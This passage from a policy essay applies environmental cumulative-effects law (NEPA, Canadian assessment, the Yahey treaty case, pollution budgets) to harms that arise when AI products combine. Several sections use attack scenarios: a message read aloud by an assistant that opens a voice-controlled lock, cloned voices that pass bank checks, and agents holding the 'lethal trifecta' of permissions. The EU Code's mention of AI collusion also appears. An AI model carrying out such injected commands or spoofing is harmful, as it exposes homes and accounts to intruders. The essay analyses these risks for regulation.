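A limit on the total pressure on a river or a power grid is useful only if the assessor knows who else is adding to that pressure. No assessor can list every contributor. The assessors of the gravel mine, for example, could not count every septic tank in the valley and every angler who might visit in the next thirty years. Environmental law therefore restricts the list, often to what is "reasonably foreseeable". The restriction matters even more for combination harms, because an assessor who leaves out the lock will find nothing wrong with the assistant.

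### Three legal tests

The best-known test comes from the US rules of 1978. They defined a cumulative impact as the environmental impact that results from the incremental impact of the project under review "when added to other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", regardless of which agency or person undertakes those actions. The rules did not define "reasonably foreseeable", and courts came to ask whether an event was likely enough that a person of ordinary prudence would take it into account.

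Canada's statute covers the likely effects of a project in combination with other activities "that have been or will be carried out". Under official guidance, "will be" includes activities whose developers already have their permits and those whose developers have publicly said they intend to apply. The European Union's directive is narrower and refers to "other existing and/or approved projects".

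Suppose a second company announces a gravel mine on the same river but has not yet applied for a permit. The assessors of the first mine would have to count it under the Canadian guidance and probably under the 1978 US rules, but not under the wording of the EU directive. The EU test is easy to apply because assessors can look up approved projects in public records. But if both companies apply in the same month, neither mine has been approved yet, so each company's assessment can leave out the other's mine.

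The EU test would be even narrower for most AI products. They need no permit, so they would not count until they went on sale.

### What national laws require

In *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts*, Nelson and Shirley (2022) searched the laws of 195 countries for provisions on cumulative effects. They confirmed that 186 had a national law on environmental impact assessment, and 113 of those laws (61 per cent) mentioned cumulative effects. This is probably an undercount, since they excluded provincial laws, laws for single industries and laws that were not online. They also found ten environmental treaties with such a provision, which bind 102 countries, including 30 with no such provision in their own assessment law.

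The provisions are often vague. Some of the definitions Nelson and Shirley examined name reasonably foreseeable actions. Others do not mention the future, and under those an assessor could arguably ignore a mine due to open next month. Some laws include interactions, or synergy, within "cumulative effects", while others treat the two as separate concepts or mention only synergy. None of the ten treaties defines the term.

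Some countries consider cumulative effects when deciding whether a project needs an assessment, which can bring in small projects that would otherwise be exempt. Others only require the finished study to cover them. The first approach would be more useful for AI, because the products in a harmful combination may each look too minor to assess. Nelson and Shirley warn that countries often implement these provisions poorly, so the 61 per cent figure describes countries' laws rather than assessors' practice.

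### The US retreat

The United States invented the test but has largely abandoned it at federal level, though some states have moved the other way. The federal shift began in 2023, when Congress amended the National Environmental Policy Act. Under the amended wording, reproduced in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *SPEED Act NEPA Redlines* (2025), agencies must describe the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of the proposed agency action". Mondaq's *Top 10 Changes in the Debt Ceiling Deal's NEPA Reforms* observed that tying the effects to the proposed action appeared to narrow the analysis of cumulative effects. But the binding rules still required that analysis.

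In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order that had told the Council on Environmental Quality to issue those rules. The Council published an interim repeal in February 2025 and made it final on 8 January 2026. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) gives lack of authority as the reason, because without the order the Council could advise other agencies but not bind them. The repeal therefore did not depend on any finding that cumulative analysis was useless.

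Between the interim and final repeals, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board that licenses railways had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court still found it inadequate, partly because the board had not fully analysed the extra drilling in the basin or the refining of the oil on the Gulf Coast.

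On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to none. Kranz and Perls (2025) explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that the Court held that courts owe agencies substantial deference. It also held that an agency need not analyse the upstream or downstream effects of projects that are separate in time or space, or that lie outside its control. The majority reasoned that the statute concerns the proposed action, here the railway, and that the board had no power over drilling or refining. The board therefore did not have to study the drilling, even if it was foreseeable. Agencies must still consider a project's own effects that occur far away or much later, such as run-off that harms fish many miles downstream. Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board could not lawfully have rejected the railway over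 what others would do with the oil.

The Court considered what a railway would lead other companies to do. A cumulative effect is different, because a twelfth farm drawing from a stream does not cause the other eleven to do so. Federal agencies have nevertheless cut back on both kinds of analysis. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) reports that the Interior Department, which manages much of the country's public land, rescinded over 80 per cent of its NEPA rules on 24 February 2026, including the requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative impacts.

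The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves interstate gas pipelines, followed on 18 June. Anchondo and Farah (2026) report in *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews* that the commission announced the change in an order approving a gas project in Ohio and Pennsylvania. It read "reasonably foreseeable effects" to mean the effects of the project under review, not those of separate projects. Its chair, Laura Swett, said that cumulative analysis wasted staff and applicants' time and money because the law did not require it.

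The SPEED Act, a bill that the U.S. House of Representatives passed in December 2025, would go further by prohibiting the analysis instead of making it optional. Under the bill, agencies "may not consider" effects that are speculative, separate in time or place, or related to separate existing or future projects.

President Trump signed a different bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, into law on 3 December 2026, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026), which calls it the biggest overhaul of energy and infrastructure permitting in decades. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a November version of the bill, keeps the phrase "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects" but limits it to effects on the U.S. environment. The phrase does not settle whether agencies must add up the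 effects of separate projects, and the energy commission had already read similar words to mean that they need not. The bill as introduced gave every agency 180 days to revise its procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), so much will depend on the procedures agencies write in 2027.

The bill's provisions on lawsuits may matter more than its definition. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a critical memo on the October version, Bookbinder (2026) explains that a court could no longer cancel a permit because of a poor environmental review. It could only send the review back for correction, and the permit would stay in force in the meantime. The October version also wrote the deference from *Seven County* into the statute. An agency that ignored the other eleven farms would then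 face little risk in court. Even before the Act passed, Farber (2026) judged in *What's Left of NEPA?* that NEPA had been "dramatically weakened" in three years.

### The case for narrowing and the case against

Supporters of narrower reviews point to delay and cost. Bagley (2026), in *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, concludes that federal permitting is a substantial drag on infrastructure, although no study reliably estimates its cost. He finds that most of the cost comes from precautions that agencies and developers take against losing in court. An agency that has lost a case for leaving out one project has good reason to make its next review cover every project anyone might mention, however remote. The Supreme Court had the same concern about "litigation-averse agencies" that write ever longer statements.

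Identifying future activities also takes a lot of labour, as Nelson and Shirley accept even though they favour cumulative assessment. Some of that labour may be pointless if the agency cannot act on the result. As Mondaq explains, the Supreme Court held in an earlier case that an agency with no power to prevent an effect is not legally its cause.

The argument from authority is weaker when the harm depends on a total. An official who licenses the twelfth farm cannot close the other eleven, but can refuse the licence or reduce the water it allows. To choose sensibly, the official has to know how much the others take. Nelson and Shirley add that naming the other contributors reveals more ways to reduce the harm and may lead legislators to regulate those contributors. In *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a letter to the House opposing the 2026 Act, Camacho,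 Glicksman and other legal scholars also argue that earlier reforms had already made reviews faster and that further cuts would gain little speed.

If Bagley is right that fear of lawsuits causes most of the burden of reviews, his evidence supports limiting lawsuits more than limiting what agencies study. But Bookbinder warns that agencies will put minimal effort into reviews if a bad one can't stop a project. Publishing a list of the other actions that assessors must count could reduce the burden while keeping the incentive to do reviews well. A court could then penalise an agency for leaving out a listed action, but not for failing to think of others.

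The reasoning in *Seven County* would excuse almost everyone if applied to AI, because companies like the lock's maker and the assistant's maker don't control each other's products. But the lock's maker could require a spoken PIN, and the assistant's maker could let owners stop the assistant from reading messages from unknown senders aloud. The test should be whether a company can change its own contribution to a combination harm, and it usually can.

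### What an AI developer can know

A developer knows a good deal about how its product will be combined with other technologies. It chose the tools its agent can use and the permissions the agent requests. It publishes the interfaces through which other companies connect, and often it can see which of them customers use. Sales data and surveys show who the typical users are and what else they own. The maker of a home assistant can easily learn from a shop's website that some homes have voice-operated locks.

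A developer knows much less about its rivals' customers than about its own. A supplier of pricing software can check whether two neighbouring fuel stations both use its program, but not whether one of them has bought a competitor's. Users also connect products in ways that no manual describes. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download may never see most of the deployments, and no developer can inspect products that do not exist yet.

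Organizations along the supply chain know different things. A company that supplies a model to thousands of applications can see total traffic but may not know what each application is for. A hospital knows that it runs two alert systems but may know little about the model inside either. The hospital may therefore foresee a combination that neither supplier can.

Developers can also go wrong by judging each possible partner product separately. Suppose 200 products that might cause harm when combined with an assistant are in development, and each has a 2 per cent chance of reaching the market within a year. None is likely enough to count on its own. But if their chances are independent, the probability that at least one does reach the market is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. It makes more sense to ask whether some product of that kind will appear. Environmental assessors similarly predict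 that people will build houses along a new road without knowing who the builders will be.

### How far the EU's duties reach

The EU's AI Act repeatedly uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" but never defines it. Its clause on interaction with other AI systems is in the definition of misuse, which means use outside a system's intended purpose. This is an odd place for it, because if an assistant reads a message aloud and a voice-controlled lock opens in response, both are working as their makers intended. A combination of two high-risk systems that each work as intended would instead come under Article 9's general duty to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, but that duty does not mention other systems. The Act's non-binding preamble does say that providers should consider risks from a system's interaction with its environment.

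Several other provisions deal with interactions more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The technical documentation must describe how the system interacts with outside hardware and software. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, including, "where relevant", their interaction with other AI systems. This last duty may be the most useful, since providers can study what customers have connected instead of guessing.

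Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information. Like *Seven County*, it makes the duty to assess a risk depend on what the assessor can do about it. But a provider can redesign its own product even when it has no authority over somebody else's, so Article 9 excludes far fewer risks than *Seven County* does.

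Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to assess "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the EU as a whole. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply. Under the Code, they should consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, what other software people may integrate the model into. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes access to tools, a tendency to collude with other AI systems, and interactions with other models.

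The Code is thus more explicit about interactions than Article 9, but only for harm on a very large scale. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks. A failure that spreads through many agents at once might qualify, but one that leaves a single front door open would not.

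Ordinary product law may come closer to covering the door example. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires anyone assessing a consumer product to consider its effect on other products, and their effect on it, if it is reasonably foreseeable that people will use them together. The lock's maker could object that the family kept the two products in the same hall but never used them together. The regulation protects health and safety, so it would not help drivers who pay too much for petrol.

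### Three cases

The lock and the assistant should be an easy case, because both are already on sale and every version of the legal test counts existing products. The lock maker has to foresee only a kind of product that can issue a spoken command, not a particular brand. Hundreds of devices can speak, too many for any lock maker to buy, but one recorded command played through a loudspeaker can stand in for all of them in a test.

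A harm can be foreseeable even when one of the technologies involved has been announced but not released. In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, and said it was not yet releasing the model widely. Some banks let customers prove their identity over the phone by speaking. A thief could use a cloned voice to get into an account even if Voice Engine and the bank's voice check both worked as designed. In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts, so a bank that reviewed its phone service the following month would have had little reason to call the danger speculative.

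The bank could have ignored Voice Engine itself under a test limited to existing products. This would have made little difference, because other companies already sold voice cloning, and in 2023 a journalist had used it to get into his own bank account. But a test that counts every announcement would waste effort, since many announced products arrive late or never. A reasonable rule would count an announced product once its developer has shown it working and described it in enough detail for others to simulate it, as Voice Engine's developer had.

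The hardest case is a combination that only a later invention makes possible. Many people who put named photographs of themselves on public websites in 2005 later became identifiable through face-search engines. Researchers had worked on face recognition for decades, but in 2005 no program could reliably match an ordinary snapshot against millions of others. The owner of a photo-sharing site could have guessed that such a program would exist one day, but not when, and had nothing to test. None of the three legal tests would have required the owner to count face search, and a test that did would have to include every conceivable invention.

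The owner could have reassessed the site later. Face recognition improved greatly in the 2010s, and from then on the combination was foreseeable to the owner of any site that still displayed such photographs. But reassessment has limits, because nobody can recall the copies that strangers have already made. Preventing bulk copying from the start would have reduced the harm without requiring the owner to predict its cause. The mixture assessment factor for chemicals has the same rationale, since it allows for substances that the regulator cannot name. Both precautions inconvenience legitimate users even if the other technology or substances never appear.

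People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. Developers can keep a dated list of the combinations they considered and their reasons for setting others aside. The list can protect them against unfair blame and help a regulator recognise real negligence.

### Registers and shared incident data

When a developer lacks information about products already in use, someone else usually has it. A public body could collect it in a register of deployments, showing which AI systems are in use and where. The AI Act provides for a limited version, an EU database of high-risk systems. Providers must enter each system's name, purpose, general description and the countries where it is available, and public authorities must register that they use it. Most private companies that use such systems do not have to register. The entries also don't show how many copies are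 in use or what they connect to. An assessor could learn from the database that a hiring tool exists, but not that most large employers in a city use tools built on the same model.

The information an assessor needs from a product register depends on how the products combine. For harms that add up, the assessor needs the number of deployments and the events that trigger them. For correlated failures, the register should name each product's underlying model. For enabling combinations, it should state what each product accepts as a command and what it sends out. Suppose a register of 1,000 home products shows 30 that read strangers' messages aloud and 20 that obey any voice. The assessor then has 600 pairs to examine instead of all 499,500 possible pairs, and could test all 20 of the products that obey with a single recorded command.

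Shared incident data can make a combination foreseeable even if nobody thought of it beforehand. A published report of one burglary, for example, would do this for the makers of voice-operated locks. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but this does not ensure that the makers of other products see the reports. NASA's scheme for aviation is a better model. Since 1976 it has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers, which it publishes without names. A similar scheme for AI would have to record which other products were present, because an investigator who examines only the voice assistant will conclude that it worked correctly.

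Neither source covers products still in development. A regulator could require companies to give it confidential notice before releasing certain kinds of product, such as agents that can operate other companies' devices. It could then warn the makers of those devices in general terms, for example by telling them to expect automated commands starting in the spring.

### What disclosure would cost

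A public register of companies whose agents read outside email, hold customer records and can send messages, the combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", could help criminals choose targets. Disclosure also has commercial costs, because the number of deployments reveals a company's sales, the name of the underlying model reveals its supplier, and advance notice reveals its plans. In some markets, publication could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. For example, a fuel station may feel safer raising its prices if it learns that all its neighbours use pricing software.

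The risks of disclosure depend on the kind of information. Sales figures would mainly help competitors, while a list of permissions would mainly help burglars. A regulator could publish the number of deployments in broad bands, except in markets where this would help firms coordinate, and keep permissions confidential while still answering questions about them. If the lock's maker described its product, the regulator might reply that about a fifth of homes with such locks also have a device that reads strangers' messages aloud. That reply would be enough to justify a test without identifying any company or household.

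A confidential register would still be a tempting target, since one break-in could expose every company in it. Hobbyists and criminals who run downloaded models on their own computers would also mostly not register, so an assessor should treat its counts as minimums.

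## Responsibility: who assesses and who must act

A register can show which other products are in use, but somebody still has to study their combined effects and act if the combined harm is too great. Environmental law has usually assigned the study to the developer seeking a permit. The company behind the gravel mine would have to predict what will happen to a salmon population that is also affected by a dam, a logging road and a housing estate. It can't inspect the dam's records or find out when the logging company will next cut, and it can't order either operator to change anything. It also wants its permit, so it has little reason to look hard for evidence of harm.

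Canada has tried this arrangement for decades. Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker (2017) report in *Looking Up, Down, and Sideways* that the analysis has generally failed at the same step. Developers can identify the valued components their own project may affect, but fail when they have to study everything else that affects those components.

### Six problems in Canadian practice

In 2006 Peter Duinker and Lorne Greig argued that Canada's cumulative effects assessments did more harm than good, because people who knew the law required them would assume that somebody was looking after the moose or the fish when nobody was. They described six problems, drawing on about two decades of researching, teaching and carrying out such assessments. They did not formally review documents, so their account is expert testimony rather than a measurement.

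Duinker and Greig objected to assessing cumulative effects one project at a time. A forestry company can study what its logging will do to a moose population, but the future of the moose also depends on hunting. Companies also often keep their plans confidential. Duinker and Greig knew of assessors who could not get other developers' plans and could not continue with a serious analysis. They wanted governments to do most of this work in regional assessments, excuse many smaller projects from assessing cumulative effects, and make developers share relevant plans.

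Developers also want approval at the lowest cost, and can fairly ask why they should study projects that other companies will profit from. Duinker and Greig again proposed making governments responsible. Developers who later used a regional study to get a permit would pay part of its cost.

Assessors also knew too little about ecological thresholds, such as the point at which a fish stock collapses. Finding one takes research over larger areas and longer periods than a single project can cover. Asking local people what they would accept may settle a question about scenery, but not how much fishing a cod stock can survive. Duinker and Greig wanted regional bodies to do the research. Until it was done, assessors would have to state the threshold they assumed in every assessment.

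Consultants usually wrote an ordinary assessment first and added a chapter on cumulative effects at the end. Duinker and Greig showed the danger with a stream whose fish are unharmed as long as 30 per cent of the water remains. One project takes 40 per cent of the flow and another 35 per cent. Neither affects the fish alone, but together they leave only 25 per cent of the water. The remedy was to treat every effect as cumulative from the start. Canada's later guidance could still miss this pair, because neither project has a detectable effect alone.

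The fifth problem was that many practitioners found cumulative effects mysterious. Researchers had tried to help by listing types, such as additive, synergistic and masking effects. Duinker and Greig had published such a list themselves, but came to think it made cumulative effects look like a special category. They preferred quantitative models of all the stresses on a valued component. Their criticism of lists is persuasive for effects on fish, but less so for AI, where the way products combine often determines who can stop the harm.

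Finally, assessors looked only a few years ahead, counted too few activities and tried to predict the single most likely future. Duinker and Greig recommended using several contrasting scenarios instead. For the salmon river, one scenario might assume no further building, another might add three more mines, and a third might combine a long drought with a second town.

Giving the duty to a government would help with access to plans and with motive. But the government would not automatically have a threshold or a good model, so it could still do the job badly.

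### What the audits found

Early audits counted how many assessments dealt with cumulative effects. McCold and Holman (1995) examined 89 US environmental assessments, which are shorter than full impact statements, and found that 35 (39 per cent) mentioned cumulative impacts. In a sample of 50 British impact statements, Cooper and Sheate (2002) found that 24 (48 per cent) used the term but only 9 (18 per cent) discussed such impacts. Counting mentions can therefore overstate how many assessments discuss cumulative impacts.

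Later reviewers looked more at quality. *Refocusing Cumulative Effects Assessment* (Greig, 2008) called performance to date "hugely disappointing". Dubé wrote in *Assessing Cumulative Effects of Canadian Waters* that assessments by industry applicants failed to track accumulating change against limits. Nearly a decade after Greig, Sinclair and colleagues wrote that developers commonly covered cumulative effects in a short separate chapter, which invariably concluded that the effects were insignificant. They named a quarry in Nova Scotia and a mine in Ontario as typical, but acknowledged that a few assessments had good parts.

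Blakley and Russell (2019), in *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment*, reviewed 171 academic papers published from 2008 to 2018. They concluded that people still did not understand the concept well and that practitioners in many regions needed more guidance from legislators and regulators. But they noted that much good practical work never appears in academic journals, so their review may understate progress. Murray and colleagues' reviews in 2018 and 2025 found few numerical thresholds and few methods for making decisions, which suggests that the weaknesses have lasted. None of these studies repeated an earlier audit with the same test, so they cannot show a precise trend.

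### A treaty broken by many permits

In north-eastern British Columbia, the damage from separate approvals led to a court case. Treaty 8, which the ancestors of the Blueberry River First Nations joined in 1900, promised that they could keep living by hunting, fishing and trapping. It also let the Crown "take up" land from time to time for purposes such as mining and lumbering. The provincial government then approved wells, roads and logging one permit at a time.

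*Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8* (Hamilton and Ettinger, 2021) describes the result. From 2012 to 2016 alone, the province licensed more than 2,600 wells and authorised 9,400 kilometres of seismic lines, the strips that companies clear to survey for oil and gas. By 2018, 91 per cent of the First Nations' territory was within 500 metres of an industrial disturbance.

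The law made it very hard to challenge any one of these permits. In 2005, the Supreme Court of Canada held that taking up land infringes a treaty right only if "no meaningful right" remains. A single well never has that effect, so a First Nation could lose every case against a single project while the projects together eventually took away the right. In 2015, Blueberry River instead sued over the combined effect of the projects. Courts twice refused to halt permits while the case was pending, and the trial took 160 days.

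On 29 June 2021, in *Yahey v. British Columbia*, Justice Emily Burke ruled that the province had breached the treaty. She asked whether permits had significantly diminished the right to hunt, fish and trap as part of a way of life, even if members could still do some of each. She found that the cumulative effects of development had significantly diminished that right, and that the province's poor methods for assessing those effects had contributed to the breach. West Coast Environmental Law (2021), a Canadian legal group that had followed the case from the start, read the judgment as a record of fragmentation, delay and unenforceable policy.

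The claimants succeeded without showing that any single permit caused the harm, because they could sue the government that had issued all of them. The gas companies were not defendants. Someone harmed by the lock and the AI assistant would have no equivalent defendant, since neither product needed a permit.

Justice Burke barred the province from authorising further activities that infringed the treaty, but delayed the order for six months so that the two sides could negotiate. The province did not appeal. Williams reports in *British Columbia reaches deal with First Nations in Canada's Montney shale play* that licensing of new wells in the Montney, the region's main gas field, stopped from the ruling until an agreement in January 2023.

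The Government of British Columbia's *Watch the Province and Blueberry River First Nations reach an agreement* states that new disturbance from oil and gas in the claim area may not exceed 750 hectares while the parties work out detailed plans, and that the yearly timber harvest falls by about 350,000 cubic metres. The limit covers the disturbance that harms the hunting grounds but leaves companies free to find ways around it. For example, they may produce as much gas as they like from land they have already disturbed (BOE Report, 2023).

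The parties soon disagreed about the limit. Blueberry River First Nations' *Update on the Implementation Agreement* (2024) says that the province wanted to remove the limit from an important area called the Gundy, and that a former chief approved the plan without the support of most of the council. *Blueberry River First Nations files claim against B.C. for the Gundy Plan* (Duncanson, Sutherland and colleagues, 2024) reports that the First Nations sued again in July 2024. In March 2025 the council exempted six permits for the energy company Petronas from the limit, according to Blueberry River First Nations (2025). CJDC-TV's *Blueberry River First Nations grants new disturbance cap permits to Petronas* reports that the council rejected two others after members who run traplines raised concerns. The people whose hunting the limit protects could therefore decide on some exceptions to it.

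The case also shows the drawback of leaving courts to assess the total harm. The ruling came six years after the claim. *Agreement with BC aside, 1000s of gas wells await Blueberry River*, a critical account from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, says that companies responded to the lawsuit with a surge of proposals, which the province quickly approved.

### Strategic assessment

Governments can also study combined effects before companies apply for permits. In a strategic assessment, a public body examines a whole region, sector or programme. It follows much the same steps as a project's assessors, but compares several patterns of development instead of judging one proposal. It can then recommend where development should go and how much to allow. A company that later applies for a permit has to show how its project fits the strategic assessment, but doesn't have to produce that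 wider assessment itself.

Sinclair and colleagues illustrate the advantage with the Bay of Fundy in eastern Canada, where companies want to generate tidal power. Fishing might affect a fish species there far more than the turbines do. A turbine company that discovered this could do nothing about it, but a government could restrict fishing. However, a strategic assessment limited to one industry can repeat the fault of a project assessment on a larger scale. For instance, a study of all AI hiring software would not help with the lock and the assistant.

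Strategic assessment is often weak in practice. Nelson (2025), in *Law and Cumulative Environmental Problems*, reports that governments use it relatively rarely and that critics say it has little influence on some decisions. In her own study of the Great Barrier Reef, however, the strategic assessment seemed, a decade later, to have significantly influenced measures to improve water quality. Such influence matters because a regional study has no effect if the officials who issue permits are free to ignore it.

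### Pollution budgets

US water law turns the total into a budget. If a river or lake is too polluted to meet its quality standard, the Clean Water Act requires the state to calculate the largest daily amount of the pollutant that would still allow it to meet the standard. This amount is the total maximum daily load. The state then divides it up:

total load = point-source shares + diffuse shares + margin of safety

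Point sources are places such as factories and sewage works that discharge through a pipe. Diffuse sources include run-off from fields and natural background pollution. The margin of safety allows for errors in the calculation.

Suppose a lake can take 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day. The state keeps 10 as a margin and allots 25 to a sewage works, 15 to a factory and 50 to farms. The sewage works and the factory now discharge 60 together and the farms discharge 110, for a total of 170. If the state tightens the two plants' permits, their discharge will fall to their combined share of 40, but the lake will still receive 150. If both plants closed, the lake would still receive 110 from the farms, which is more than it can take.

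This is roughly what has happened across the country. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed state officials about a sample of long-established budgets. The officials reported that 83 per cent of the budgets had met their targets for point sources, but only 20 per cent had met those for diffuse sources. Pollution had fallen in many of the waters, but few had fully recovered. The budgets assigned everyone a share, but regulators had firm control over only some of the polluters. The Clean Water Act requires permits for discharges from pipes but relies on state programmes and voluntary measures for most farm run-off.

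### New Jersey's power to refuse

A 2020 New Jersey law lets officials refuse a new source of pollution because of the burdens a neighbourhood already bears. It covers eight kinds of facility, including landfills, scrap yards and major sources of air pollution, in "overburdened" communities. A community qualifies if at least 35 per cent of its households have low incomes, at least 40 per cent of its residents belong to a minority, or at least 40 per cent of its households have limited English.

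The applicant must describe both the existing burdens and its own contribution, and hold a public hearing. State officials use 26 indicators, which the law calls stressors. If a new facility would cause or add to a combined burden higher than other communities bear, the state must refuse the permit unless the facility serves a compelling public interest in that community. If the applicant wants to expand an existing facility or renew a major air-pollution permit, the state can only impose conditions.

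This reverses the usual argument about small shares, because even a modest addition of pollution can be grounds for refusal if the neighbourhood already has too much. However, the law's test compares communities with one another, so it would not detect a rise in pollution that was equal everywhere. The law also does little about the total pollution that existing facilities have already produced.

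Recycling and construction groups challenged the rules that put the law into effect. The New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division upheld the rules on 5 January 2026 (*In the Matter of the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection*). In July, the state's highest court agreed to review four parts of them, and it will consider whether a business that has operated for decades without a required approval counts as "new" (Antzoulis, 2026, *New Jersey Supreme Court to Review NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules*). The rules remain in force during the review.

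There is little evidence yet of how often the state will refuse. The best-known dispute is over a gas-fired backup power plant at a Newark sewage works that spilled hundreds of millions of gallons of raw sewage after losing power in a 2012 storm. Lowenstein Sandler's *Environmental Justice Is Here to Stay in New Jersey* reports that the state approved the plant with 11 conditions, under an earlier administrative order. Inside Climate News' *The Fight Over New Jersey's Tough Environmental Justice Law* adds that two judges halted construction while residents and the city challenged the project. It also quotes a business association's complaint that the rules have had "a chilling effect". If so, some companies may never apply, and a count of refusals would not include them.

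### Who could hold the duty for AI?

No public authority has approved most of the AI products that might combine, so there is no obvious equivalent of the province in *Yahey*. The parties that might take on that role differ in what they can observe, what they can change and whether they would gain from finding a problem.

A model's developer is best placed to deal with correlated failures that start in the model. If ten employers use hiring software built on one model, the developer can correct the shared error for all ten at once. But the developer can do nothing about a rival's model that rejects the same applicants.

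A deployer, the person or organisation that puts the product into use, can sometimes solve the problem alone. A hospital whose two AI alert systems overload its nurses can switch one off, and it has a reason to because it suffers from the resulting delays. A fuel station has little reason to act, because it earns more if its pricing program and its neighbour's keep prices high. A family with a voice-operated lock has good reason to act but can hardly run a safety assessment.

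The operator of a shared platform, such as a marketplace where companies' agents trade, can observe many deployments together. It can also slow or disconnect an agent within seconds, far faster than a court could. Reid and colleagues warn that misaligned incentives create new kinds of failure when several organisations' agents share a platform. The operator has incentives too, since it may earn a fee on every transaction. It can also miss connections that bypass the platform. For example, a smart-home service might list the lock and the assistant in the same house without recording that one can hear the other.

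A sector regulator starts from the valued component. An energy regulator, for example, is responsible for the grid whatever threatens it, and may be able to give orders to several companies at once. A sector regulator's main weakness is that its authority may not extend beyond its sector. When a thief uses a cloned voice to get into a bank account, the bank's regulator may have no authority over the company that made the voice model.

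A central AI body could cover those gaps. It could keep the register, notice when products in several sectors rely on the same model, and test combinations that no single regulator would think of. But it would know less about hospitals than a health regulator does. If it could only give advice, its studies might also have as little influence as the weaker strategic assessments.

Experience with environmental assessment supports dividing the work. Sinclair and colleagues want the law to clearly require government agencies to give developers the information they lack about other activities. For AI, the central body could give companies a list of products and scenarios to test their own products against. The sector regulator would set the limit and have the power to enforce it. When a case falls between two regulators, the central body would need the power to assign it to one of them, so that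 someone acts.

This would still leave gaps where agents interact on the open internet. For each risk they examine, Reid and colleagues identify who can act, or what is missing if no existing actor can. But they do not directly analyse interactions between two consumers' agents, where there may be no organisation on either side to hold a duty.

### Dividing a limit and dividing the blame

When harms add up, a regulator can set a total limit and divide it among the contributors, as US states divide a pollution budget. Suppose the receptionists of a regional health service can answer 1,000 calls an hour, and patients themselves place up to 700. If the regulator keeps 100 as a margin, 200 are left for AI assistants that phone on patients' behalf. It might reserve 50 of these for new companies and people who build their own assistants, and divide the other 150 among the three companies already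 in the market. If those companies have 9 million, 4 million and 2 million users, their proportional shares would be 90, 40 and 20 calls an hour.

Every way of dividing the call budget favours somebody. Shares based on last year's calls would reward the company whose assistant redialled most often, equal shares would penalise the company with the most users, and an auction would favour the richest company. Home-built assistants are like farm run-off into a lake. If they made 250 calls an hour, they alone would exceed the budget. But the health service can put unidentified automated calls at the back of the queue, which has no equivalent for run-off.

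Dividing the blame for harm caused by an interaction is harder. In the earlier clinic example, the AI scheduler alone added 10 missed appointments per 1,000 and the email system alone added 20, but together they added 70. Removing the scheduler would prevent 50 of these, and removing the email system would prevent 60. If each supplier paid for the missed appointments that removing its product would prevent, the two would pay for 110 when their products added only 70.

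In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed solving this kind of problem by averaging each component's contribution over every order in which the components could arrive. The scheduler adds 10 if it arrives first and 50 if it arrives second, so its share is 30. The email system adds 20 or 60, so its share is 40, and the two shares add up to 70. The same method divides the blame equally between the lock and the assistant.

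Two companies can share the blame equally without having an equal duty to act. The lock's maker might be able to require a spoken PIN at little cost, while the assistant's maker would have to restrict a feature that millions of people use. It would then make sense to require the lock's maker to act and perhaps to have the other company share the cost. If the law required only that one of them act, each could wait for the other.

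### The school in Minab

All of these calculations require someone to know what each component did. The public does not know this about the worst recent case, which Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

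The published accounts emphasise different parts of the system. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that a human makes the final decision and that he does not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

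These accounts could all be true. Suppose an old record listed the building as a military site. The software could have displayed the record correctly, a model could have summarised it accurately, and an officer could have approved the strike without time to check. In that case the outdated record would be the clearest fault, but the speed of the system could explain why nobody caught it. The software or the model may instead have introduced an error, or people may have ignored a correct warning. The public evidence doesn't show which happened.

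A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many people may have worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. An investigator would need the record as it stood that day, what the software displayed, anything the model wrote, who raised warnings and how long the officer had. The investigator could then rerun the case with current data, or without the model, to see whether the recommendation changed.

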